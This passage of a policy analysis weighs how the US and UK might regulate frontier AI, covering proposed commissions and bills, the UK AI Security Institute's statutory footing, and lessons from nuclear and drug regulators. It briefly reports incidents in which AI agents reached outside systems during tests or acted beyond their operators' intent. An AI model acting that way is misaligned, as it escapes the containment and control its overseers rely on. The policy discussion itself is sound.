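Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose California district includes part of Silicon Valley, has called for an agency like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The president appoints the commission's five members, with the Senate's consent, to staggered five-year terms. No more than three can belong to the same party. Under the statute, a president can remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

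With that structure, stopping a frontier model would normally take a majority of commissioners instead of one cabinet member. The commerce secretary's unexplained letter to Anthropic makes this attractive, because if the secretary made the decision, as under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could reasonably wonder whether its relations with the president would affect it. But the secretary can act faster than a commission, which matters if a model is already causing harm. Congress could therefore let a commission's chair issue a short-term emergency order that expires unless the other members confirm it.

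The independence Congress can promise a regulator depends on *Trump v. Slaughter*. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, without alleging any of the grounds that the law requires. A 1935 Supreme Court decision, *Humphrey's Executor*, had upheld that protection, and the administration asked the Court to overrule it. The Court let the dismissal stand while it considered the case, and heard argument in December 2025. On the administration's view, an AI commission could have fixed terms and a balance of parties, but the president could dismiss any member over a vote. Trump also dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in June 2025. The Court has treated the Federal Reserve as a special case because of its history, which a new AI agency could not easily match. Khanna's model could still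 make interference slower and more visible, because a president would have to dismiss commissioners openly and win Senate confirmation for their successors, but Congress could not rely on it to prevent interference.

Other Supreme Court rulings limit a regulator of any structure. The Court expects Congress to clearly authorize rules of great economic or political importance, no longer defers to agencies on unclear statutes, and requires a jury trial for some civil penalties.

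### Congress in December 2026

Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a committee to amend and vote on the bill in September. He also wanted to add requirements for containing models during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill's latest action as its referral to committee on 23 July.

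Senators were also under pressure to act that month. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that members of both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. Five days later, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal, the sponsors of the 2025 testing bill, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. None of this had produced a law by December.

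The sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in January. Democratic control should help Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, who is in line to replace Ted Cruz as chair. She wants binding standards and, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a federal role in testing.

Democrats will decide which bills reach a vote, but they cannot enact one alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto by President Trump takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers. A regulator with power to stop releases would therefore need Republican support. Preemption of state laws is the obvious concession to offer in return, but the groups behind the September letter have already warned Congress not to give up strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

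Members also disagree about which committee should handle the legislation. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees, Energy and Commerce first and Science second, while Science alone approved the CAISI bill. The choice of committee depends partly on the choice of regulator. Science oversees NIST, so putting a testing center there strengthens the committee's claim to jurisdiction. Rules for companies that trade across state lines usually belong to Energy and Commerce. Giving Homeland Security a shutdown power would involve another committee. The FRONTIER Act would send reports on emergency orders to the commerce and judiciary committees of both chambers, but not to Science.

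Slotkin (2026), a Democratic senator from Michigan, wants a joint committee with members from both chambers and both parties to handle AI legislation and oversight. The precedent is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946 and abolished in 1977. That committee could send bills directly to the House and the Senate, so a nuclear bill did not have to pass through several committees in each. Existing committees would have to give up some of their power to give a new committee the same power over AI.

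## What would a statutory footing change for the UK AI Security Institute?

A statutory footing would make AISI harder for ministers to close or redirect, but it would not by itself oblige any company to hand over a model. Parliament would have to add a power to compel access, and further powers to stop a dangerous release. British politicians and campaigners have proposed all of these since 2024, often under the label "AI bill". The government had introduced no such bill by early December 2026, when its business secretary opposed even compulsory testing.

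### What AISI does and how it gets models

AISI grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up in 2023, and became an institute around the time of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November. Ministers did this without an Act, which made it quick. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, told MPs that the EU's AI Office would not be fully functional for two to three years, whereas the British institute could already evaluate models. But ministers can also change AISI without an Act. In February 2025, without a vote in Parliament, they replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

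The AI Security Institute (AISI) is still a research organisation inside a government department. Its staff test how well frontier models can hack, help with biological and chemical weapons or evade human control, and they try to break the models' safeguards. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests and bringing skilled researchers into government for less than companies pay. The Associated Press's comparison with the American testing centre implies that AISI has a budget of roughly $80 million a year.

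Developers provide their models to AISI by agreement. Westminster Brief records that in May 2026 a minister told Parliament that AISI was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic over Mythos. That is a good record for a body with no legal powers, but "engaged" is vague, and the minister did not say how long AISI had to test each model or whether any developer changed anything as a result.

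A developer that stopped cooperating with AISI would break no British law. It could refuse access to a model, offer it only a day before launch, keep its own test results private or release the model against AISI's advice. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI's access to unreleased models has been under threat. Ritchie complains in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that AISI has no power to respond even when it identifies a serious risk.

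In May 2024, before Labour took office, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called on the next government to publicly name developers that did not submit models for testing before release, according to Wired-Gov. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reported that the committee also wanted ministers to be ready to legislate if existing regulators lacked the necessary powers. Naming a company takes little effort, but it works only if the company cares about its reputation in Britain.

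AISI can test an open-weight model without permission once the developer has published the weights, but by then it can only warn people about the model. A legal right to access models before release would therefore matter most for developers with the least reason to grant access voluntarily.

### Labour's promise of binding rules

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech two weeks after the election was more cautious. It said the government would seek to establish appropriate legislation but named no bill.

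That November, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said he planned to make the developers' voluntary commitments legally binding and to turn AISI into an arm's-length body, a public body that ministers fund but do not run from day to day. In January 2025 the government responded to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a growth strategy it had commissioned. According to ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, the government promised in that response to change AISI from an advisory body to a statutory one.

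Ministers kept postponing the public consultation that was supposed to come before the bill. According to a UK Parliament transcript, one witness told a parliamentary committee that the consultation was now rumoured for the new year. The government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and the witness expected it to be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT. In mid-2025 ministers delayed the bill again while they considered a wider one that would also cover copyright.

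During 2025, ministers' answers to Parliament gradually stopped mentioning a frontier bill and stressed the existing regulators. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, set out the later position on 28 April 2026, in a written answer to a member's question about independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. He said that the government wanted to regulate nearly all AI where people use it, and that AISI's job was to gather evidence for government decisions. This does not really answer the question, because a hospital or bank that uses a model cannot check whether the model can design a weapon.

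In Keir Starmer's last months as prime minister, the government reportedly considered requiring developers to submit models for testing before release, but it introduced no bill before Andy Burnham took over in July 2026. The idea came up again on 8 July, when Narayan told the Commons business committee that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, and noted that AISI already had early access to recent models from leading developers. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported this in August, after OpenAI and Meta had disclosed that models had reached outside systems during tests.

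### Three kinds of statute

Suppose Larkmoor, the invented developer, is American and wants to launch its model in Britain on 1 June. In April, AISI asks for an early copy.

If Parliament had put AISI on a statutory footing and done nothing else, Larkmoor's legal position would be the same as today, and it could still say no. AISI would be more independent, though. It would have a legal duty to study frontier risks and probably to report to Parliament every year, so it could publish the refusal without asking a minister. Closing the institute would normally take another Act.

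If AISI could compel access and information, it would send Larkmoor a notice demanding the model and the company's own test results by 1 May, and a refusal would bring a fine. Ofcom, the communications regulator, already has a similar power over internet platforms. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, it can demand information from them and fine those that fail to provide it up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. If AISI then found on 20 May that Larkmoor's model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, it could tell the company, ministers and perhaps the public, but Larkmoor could still launch the model on 1 June.

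Only a full regulator could order Larkmoor to postpone the launch. It could also set conditions in advance, such as better safeguards or identity checks on customers, and it might regulate the training run. Power over training would apply to few companies, because most frontier developers train their models abroad. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Parliament has more leverage over it than over Larkmoor. For most other developers, the practical threat would be exclusion from the British market.

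Kyle's plan combined two of these. The arm's-length body belongs to the first kind of statute, and making the commitment to submit models binding would have amounted to compulsory access. Kyle never published a draft, so it is unclear whether AISI or another body would have enforced the commitments.

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, has proposed a different body. *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026) describes a statutory AI Authority that would coordinate existing regulators, identify gaps between them and monitor systemic risks from AI. The Authority would cover AI across the economy and would not take over AISI's testing. Holmes first introduced the bill in 2023. He cites research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body that studies AI and data, which found 89% public support for an independent regulator. That figure is little evidence of support for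 Holmes's Authority in particular, because its main job would be to coordinate other regulators.

Several proposals go as far as calling for a full regulator. ControlAI wants AISI itself to become one, with authority to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a dedicated regulator that can compel access for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when it finds harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). ControlAI has also drafted a more drastic *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence and create powers to monitor and restrict work that might lead to it. Officials would then have to decide how close to superintelligence a project may come, which is at least as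 hard as deciding whether a model is safe to release.

In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, called for an AI law. It wants an oversight body "with teeth" that covers the entire AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). The committee is mostly concerned with how people use AI. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) discusses facial recognition in public places, the profiling of prisoners and software that flags workers for discipline. The committee found that no single body coordinates the regulators, and that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Its proposed regulator would therefore have a much wider remit than AISI, and frontier safety might have to compete with discrimination and privacy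 cases for staff.

| Kind of statute | Can Larkmoor refuse a test? | Can anyone stop the launch? | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duties, no powers over companies | Yes | No | Kyle's arm's-length body; in a different form, Holmes's AI Authority |
| Power to compel access and information | No | No | Compulsory testing before release |
| Full regulator | No | Yes | ControlAI; the Ada Lovelace Institute |

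### The Commons committee's ten gaps

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, made the most thorough British case for new powers on 18 November 2026. On 13 October it had heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who left over safety concerns, and then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). AISI appeared last, alongside senior officials.

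In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs praise AISI's work as invaluable and then explain why it is not enough. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see new models before release or that companies will disclose incidents. Nor does it guarantee that anybody will act if AISI and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee identifies ten gaps and makes recommendations on each:

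1. The law does not define which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. No public body has a statutory power to get access to models.
3. Nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims.
4. Controls are too weak on training, on containment and on companies' internal use of models before release.
5. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release.
6. They do not have to report incidents.
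7. No authority can restrict or halt deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse, such as the publication of a model's weights.
9. People harmed by AI lack adequate ways to hold companies liable and obtain redress.
10. Whistleblowers lack adequate protection.

Giving AISI the power to compel access and information would close the second and sixth gaps and partly close the third. Closing the fourth, fifth, seventh and eighth requires somebody to set conditions or forbid something, which is a regulator's work. Liability and whistleblowing are mainly matters for courts and employment tribunals, so Parliament could legislate on them without creating a new body.

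The first gap affects most of the others. A regulator cannot sensibly halt a release without some idea of how much risk is too much. The committee holds that the government, advised by researchers and answerable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. AISI could then measure whether a model exceeds the limit without choosing the limit itself.

MPs also set out five approaches that may all be necessary: targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for people who misuse models, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm is potentially the widest. It resembles the duty in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect people so far as is reasonably practicable. An employer prosecuted under that Act must prove that it was not reasonably practicable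 to do more. A comparable duty would make AI developers justify their precautions even where no regulator had written a rule about them. It would also leave careful developers unsure how much testing was enough, at least until courts or official guidance settled the question.

The committee acknowledges that the main practical obstacle is that American and Chinese firms, which are outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Chinese developers also increasingly publish their models' weights. A British power to halt deployment could keep such a model out of a commercial service in Britain, but it would be no more effective against downloaded copies than the suspension power in the FRONTIER Act.

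### Should the tester also be the regulator?

The committee stresses that AISI is not a regulator, and wants to protect and strengthen the institute's voluntary cooperation with companies and its access to talent. Both aims are reasons to give enforcement powers to a separate body.

Cooperation works partly because companies do not expect AISI to punish them. A developer that shows AISI an unfinished model gets free advice from experts who may find flaws its own staff have missed. If the same experts could fine it, the developer's lawyers would want to approve every conversation, and the company might send only what the law required. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) faces the same difficulty with victims of hacking, because the data protection regulator can fine companies for poor security. In 2023 the NCSC agreed with the regulator not to pass on information a victim had shared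 in confidence without first asking for the victim's consent.

Staffing raises another problem. Some researchers who join AISI to study frontier models will later want to work for the companies that build them, and a regulator would need strict rules about such moves. A similar issue has already arisen at ARIA, the public research funding agency. In a letter of 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, objected to Matt Clifford's plan to remain ARIA's chair while taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. The committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) calls this a clear conflict of interest. Clifford had also advised the prime minister on AI. If AISI could order a company to withdraw its main product, a similar move by one of its directors would look much worse.

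If AISI became the regulator, it would also have to regulate itself. In 2026, it was one of the organisations whose AI agents did things their operators had not intended. It stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. A separate regulator could have checked that investigation and set conditions for restarting the tests.

There is also a good case for making AISI the regulator instead of creating a separate one. The Ada Lovelace Institute complains that AISI has built excellent technical capacity that remains disconnected from regulatory action, and a separate regulator might repeat that mistake. It would have to compete with AISI and the developers for a small number of specialists, and if it lost, it would tend to accept whatever the companies told it. A separate regulator could also delay action. If AISI discovered a serious flaw ten days before a launch, its staff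 would have to explain it to a second team, which might want to repeat the tests.

Keeping AISI separate from a new regulator would not fully protect its access either, because a developer angry about the regulator could still retaliate against AISI. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026), citing The Guardian, reports that officials fear AISI could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator is created.

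The argument for separation seems stronger, provided Parliament also gives the regulator its own right to demand models and documents. Without that right, the regulator would depend on what AISI had obtained through developers' goodwill. Parliament could let the regulator commission tests from AISI and require AISI to report imminent dangers, while keeping routine findings confidential. Developers would then know in advance what AISI might pass on. The judgement in favour of separation draws on other fields, because no country has tried both arrangements for frontier AI. The European Commission, which can both evaluate a model and fine its developer, may soon provide better evidence. If American developers proved as open with the Commission as they are with AISI, much of the case for separation would disappear.

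Some people want neither design. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, a peer who had served in the last Conservative government opposed a single AI regulator and preferred that existing regulators apply common principles (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The peer also praised AISI as something Britain was doing well. Supporting AISI is compatible with opposing a single regulator as long as developers continue to cooperate.

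### Who would write the rules?

A statute that gave AISI only duties would need few rules. The Act would list AISI's functions, and ministers would agree its budget and priorities with its board. Parliament could question its directors, read its annual report and vote on its funding as part of the department's budget. MPs can already do most of this, but an Act could require AISI to report to Parliament directly.

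Compulsory testing would involve more delegation. Somebody would have to decide which models the duty covers and what a developer must provide. Ministers could settle coverage by statutory instrument, preferably under the affirmative procedure, and AISI could design the tests. Putting the tests themselves in the Act would be a mistake. According to AISI research that Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, describes, the length of the hacking tasks that AI could complete unaided was doubling every eight months, and then in under five months by February 2026. If a bill and its regulations took two years, tasks doubling in length every five months would grow by a factor of

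2^(24/5) ≈ 28

by the time the law took effect. At the earlier rate of eight months they would grow eightfold. Either way, a test that separated dangerous models from safe ones when MPs debated it would be nearly useless when officials came to apply it.

Creating a full regulator would give Parliament a harder choice about who makes the rules. It could let the regulator's board make binding rules, as the Financial Conduct Authority's does. It could reserve that power for ministers, who would sign regulations on the regulator's advice. Or it could follow the Online Safety Act, under which Ofcom drafts codes of practice, the secretary of state lays them before Parliament, and either House has 40 days to reject them. Ministers can also direct Ofcom to change a draft code on certain grounds, including national security.

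The first arrangement is the fastest and gives politicians the least control. Ministerial regulations would make it clearer to Parliament whom to blame, but they would also let a government soften a rule because a developer had threatened to leave or promised to build a data centre. One division of labour would follow the business committee's principle that government should decide what risk is acceptable. Ministers could set a limit by regulation, for example that no public model may give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, and both Houses would vote on it. The regulator would then decide how to test for that and could change the test without returning to Parliament. Policy and method are hard to separate here, though, because a regulator that decided what "substantial" meant would be making much of the policy.

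Under Holmes's bill, the secretary of state would create the AI Authority by regulations, so members voting for the bill would approve the authority's purpose and main functions before seeing its full design. Critics of the Canadian government's AI bill made a similar objection to the powers it delegated, though Holmes's bill would delegate much weaker ones.

### The government's position in December 2026

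Ministers have spent more on AI security since the summer but have not committed to a bill. On 7 September Narayan, by then minister for AI in the Cabinet Office, made a written statement about the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. The statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), sets out £115 million from the Defence Investment Plan for two new programmes, one on AI biosecurity and the other a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. It assigns neither to AISI. Narayan promises that AISI's work will continue, with tighter limits on internet access and real-time monitoring of its tests.

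The statement's legal measures mostly concern defence against attacks. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make organisations in health, energy, transport and other critical services manage cyber risks, including those that AI creates. Narayan's account of the incidents gives little reason to stop at defensive measures. Narayan says that the affected organisations had met their jurisdictions' cyber security standards, and that better controls on the agents would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. The developers and testers were responsible for those controls, but the statement proposes no new legal duty on them.

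Two weeks later, Narayan (2026) gave Byrne a slightly more open answer, saying in a letter of 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". By October, ministers were struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

On 29 November, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned Burnham in a letter that current safety techniques "have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They also believed, though with high uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Downing Street published the letter the next day. With a statutory duty to report, AISI could have published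 such a warning even if the prime minister had preferred to keep it private.

Burnham quoted the letter to a committee of senior MPs on 30 November and called for an international agreement, but announced no new powers for the institute that wrote it. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will lead in 2027, to agree principles on human control, transparency and independent verification. He has indicated that such principles should come before a dedicated British bill, but accepted that the world could not wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027 to act. If a British bill waited for the summit, ministers could hardly pass it before 2028, and a general election must be held by August 2029.

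Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, went further in a BBC interview on 6 December, rejecting a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release. He argued that Britain could lose access to the models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) adds that he pointed to the concentration of frontier development in the United States and China. Constantin reports that he also said no country could pass such a law alone.

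His worry is reasonable for a full regulator, because a developer might well launch late in Britain, or not at all, if it feared that officials could block the product. The worry is weaker for a duty to provide models for testing. Most leading developers already let AISI test their models, so the duty would add little to their costs and would mainly stop them from withdrawing access later. Putting AISI on a statutory footing without that duty would give them no reason to leave.

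A voluntary arrangement does not guarantee access either. In June the US Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic cut off British customers along with everyone else, though no British law had provoked it. According to MLex, the Commons science committee concluded from the American restrictions that even an ally could deprive Britain of critical technologies. Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. That is legally correct, but developers will accept those terms only if they want British customers more than they dislike the terms, and neither Byrne nor Reynolds can yet show how a large developer would choose.

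## Why let an agency write the rules, and what do nuclear, drug and aviation regulators show?

Supporters of letting an agency write the rules argue that specialists can set better safety requirements than legislators and revise them sooner. The American record supports the claim about expertise better than the claim about speed, because a major federal rule often takes two to four years. Nuclear, drug and aviation regulators have kept dangerous products off the market, though sometimes with long delays. But these regulators can measure safety much better than anyone can for frontier AI, and they seldom deal with a product that anyone can copy.

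### The argument for delegation

Most of the proposals since 2023 rely on some version of this argument:

1. Frontier AI changes faster than legislators can amend a statute.
2. Good safety rules require technical knowledge, some of which companies and intelligence agencies keep secret.
3. Models, and the ways companies release them, differ too much for one fixed text to suit them all.
4. The legislature should therefore set the aims and limits, and a specialist agency should write the detailed rules and keep them up to date.

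The conclusion also depends on the agency doing better than the legislature on speed, knowledge and flexibility, an assumption that supporters seldom spell out. Even if legislation is too slow for AI, an agency's rules might be too slow as well.

### How long does a federal rule take?

Congress and agencies are both slow. By December 2026, three and a half years after Sam Altman asked for a frontier AI regulator, Congress had passed no law creating one. The consumer group Public Citizen found that economically significant rules, roughly those with yearly effects of at least $100 million, took an average of about 2.5 years to become final after they were first listed on the government's agenda, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). The Environmental Protection Agency took almost four. At the average pace, an AI rule listed on the day Altman testified in May 2023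 would have become final in about November 2025.

Rules tend to take longer when agencies consult the public early. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* found that significant rules took an average of 4.4 years when the agency first asked the public whether and how to regulate, twice as long as those without that step. A frontier AI agency would probably want to take that step, since so much about the subject is unsettled. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, studied 16 rules in 2009 and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14.

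Public Citizen wants more regulation, which gives it a reason to stress delay, and 16 rules are a small sample. According to a Cato Institute article, people who call the rulemaking process broken often rely on anecdotes. That is a fair caution about the 14-year rule, but it doesn't refute Public Citizen's averages.

An agency in a hurry can sometimes skip the comment stage. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) found that agencies issued two to ten major rules a year without a prior draft between 2013 and January 2025, excluding the pandemic years. They issued another 55 in response to COVID-19. An AI regulator could use this route after a serious incident, but it would have to persuade a court that the ordinary procedure was impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. It could not cite an emergency to justify routine updates.

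The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, is a current test of how fast an agency can rewrite its rules under presidential orders. Executive Order 14300 of 23 May 2025 gave it nine months to propose a complete revision and 18 months to finish, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. In March 2026 officials said they would meet the final deadline of 23 November, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). But by 1 September, Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed 15 of the order's rules as due in 2027. In Murphy's *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (2026), the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the work would continue "well into next year".

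Even so, the NRC has moved faster than the averages. It proposed a rule on the use of government test data on 2 April 2026 and finalised it on 22 October, after receiving 136 comments (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). The main rewrite of reactor licensing rules will take about 21 months from the president's order if the NRC publishes it in February as planned. A determined agency can therefore make a narrow rule in seven months and a broad one in under two years, at least when it already has staff and a settled body of law.

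A new AI agency would have neither, and it would probably also have to send its significant rules to the White House for review. A February 2025 executive order extended this review to independent agencies (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *Summary of the Nuclear Bills*). Four NRC rules spent between 56 and 211 days under review, according to the group's tracker (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026).

The speed of AI is therefore a better argument for powers that an agency can use without making a new rule each time. An agency can refuse one application, demand one more test or issue non-binding guidance within weeks. It needs authority from a rule or statute to do so, but it does not have to rewrite that text for every new model.

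### Secret knowledge and varied cases

The argument from expertise is stronger. Developers know the most about their own models, and nobody should publish details of how a model could help someone make a pathogen. A regulator can receive this information in confidence and employ people who understand it, which a legislature of several hundred members cannot easily do.

But creating a regulator by statute does not make it expert. CAISI has technical staff but still depends on developers for access to their models. Much of the benefit would come from funding and a legal right to information, and Congress could grant both without letting the agency write safety rules.

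Secrecy also makes notice-and-comment rulemaking harder. American courts generally expect an agency to publish the important data behind a draft rule so that people can challenge it. A safety limit based on a classified benchmark would therefore be hard to defend, though the agency could publish the limit and keep the test questions secret.

The nuclear record gives mixed evidence on whether agencies handle varied cases well. The NRC acknowledges that its older rules assumed reactors cooled by ordinary water, so companies with other designs had to seek exemptions. Its new rule for all designs, Part 53, took more than five years and is the first new licensing framework since 1989, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*. The agency could have replaced its rules decades earlier. Exemptions were more useful than this power to rewrite the rules, because they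 let the NRC consider an unusual reactor without waiting for a new rule.

Legislators could instead write a general duty, such as the ban on unreasonable risk in California's vetoed bill, and let courts apply it to each model. But courts usually act after someone has been harmed, whereas an agency can tell a developer what the duty requires before a model is released.

### Nuclear power: one agency, two jobs

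From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and licensed the plants. Critics said it put promotion first. In hearings that began in 1972, experts from its own laboratories expressed doubts about the emergency cooling systems meant to stop a reactor core from melting. In 1974 Congress split the commission, giving licensing to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and promotion to a research agency that the Energy Department later absorbed. The 1973 oil crisis also influenced the split, because Congress wanted one agency to lead energy research.

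The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the model for Ro Khanna's proposed AI commission, but most of the federal AI plans would recreate the conflict between promoting and regulating a technology, which Congress tried to end for nuclear power in 1974. The Commerce Department, where the FRONTIER Act would put the regulator, also promotes American AI exports. The NRC's separation from promotion has weakened too. Since January 2025, its mission statement has included a role in enabling nuclear technology (NRC, 2026). Under the 2025 order, it must also balance safety against the benefits of nuclear energy for the economy and national security (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025).

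NRC licensing has been slow and expensive. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing its first design application. It applied at the end of 2016. The NRC's staff finished their technical review in 2020, but the commission did not complete the rule certifying the design until January 2023. The NRC also charges applicants by the hour, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance argued that this open-ended cost kept new companies out (*Group calls for NRC licensing fee reform to spur advanced nuclear*, Nuclear News, 2021).

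People disagree about how much the NRC contributed to the decline in American reactor building. The physicist Bernard Cohen blamed "regulatory ratcheting", in which officials kept tightening requirements while plants were under construction, and estimated that it had quadrupled costs. But utilities were already cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. At the time of those cancellations, interest rates were high and electricity demand was growing more slowly than the utilities had forecast.

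In a 2020 study in Joule, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, contributed over half of the rise in nuclear plant construction costs between 1976 and 1987. They attributed the increased cost of containment buildings only partly to safety rules. Some of the extra supervision may have been a response to regulation, so the two causes are hard to separate.

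The most recent large project suggests that licensing was not the main obstacle. The NRC licensed two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia in 2012, after about four years of review. The owners finished them in 2024, at more than twice the original cost estimate. The regulator probably made reactors substantially more expensive, especially when it changed requirements during construction, but the evidence does not support blaming it for most of the decline.

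Congress and the president have since pushed the NRC to license reactors faster. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024, which the Senate passed by 88 votes to 2 according to S&P Global, aims to cut licensing times and fees. Executive Order 14300 sets an 18-month limit for decisions on building and operating a new reactor. The NRC reviewed the construction permit for TerraPower's Kemmerer plant in Wyoming in 18 months instead of the scheduled 27, though TerraPower will need a separate licence to operate the plant. But the NRC had also finished its review of the Hermes 1 test reactor three months early in 2023, before either reform.

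Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's October 2026 rule on hearings, opponents of a licence should get a decision in about a year in most cases. Hearings will start while staff are still reviewing the application, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Such changes save time without lowering the safety standard.

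Other reforms could affect safety. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that a November rule limits the independent committee that reviews reactor safety to new or especially important issues. The NRC is also reconsidering its assumption that every dose of radiation, however small, adds to the risk of cancer. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, says the president's orders have compromised the NRC's independence, which Nieh denies. Serious accidents are so rare that nobody will know for many years whether the faster system is as safe as the old one.

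Nuclear power resembles frontier AI most closely at the training stage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that training requires huge, visible data centres and scarce chips, and suggests that governance could focus on five to ten companies. This supports licensing the data centre or the training run. The comparison is less useful after training, because a thief can copy a model's weights but not a reactor. A hosted model is still like a reactor in that its operator keeps control of it and can shut it down.

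The likeness also breaks down over measurement. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes proposals for "affirmative safety", under which AI developers would have to show that certain risks stay below a set limit. The NRC can use such limits because engineers have decades of data on how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail. One of its benchmarks is no more than one damaged core per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. For a fleet of about 95 reactors, that means:

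95 × 1/10,000 = 0.0095 damaged cores a year, or about one every 105 years

These estimates can be badly wrong, especially when several systems fail together, but a regulator can compare them with experience and correct them. No AI developer has comparable failure rates for the parts of a model.

### Drugs: the maker must prove its case

American drug regulation grew out of disasters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recounts that Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe after a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. The 1938 law let a company start selling a drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, used that power to hold up thalidomide, a sedative, by repeatedly asking the company for better evidence. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children,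 mostly in countries that had allowed its sale.

Congress reversed the default in 1962, and since then a company has had to wait for the FDA's approval and provide evidence that its drug both works and is safe. The company usually tests the drug on animals, then on a small group of people, and finally on hundreds or thousands of patients, some of whom receive a placebo or an existing treatment. The FDA's reviewers examine the results and can reanalyse the data. If the results are inconclusive, the drug stays off the market, because the FDA does not have to prove that it is harmful.

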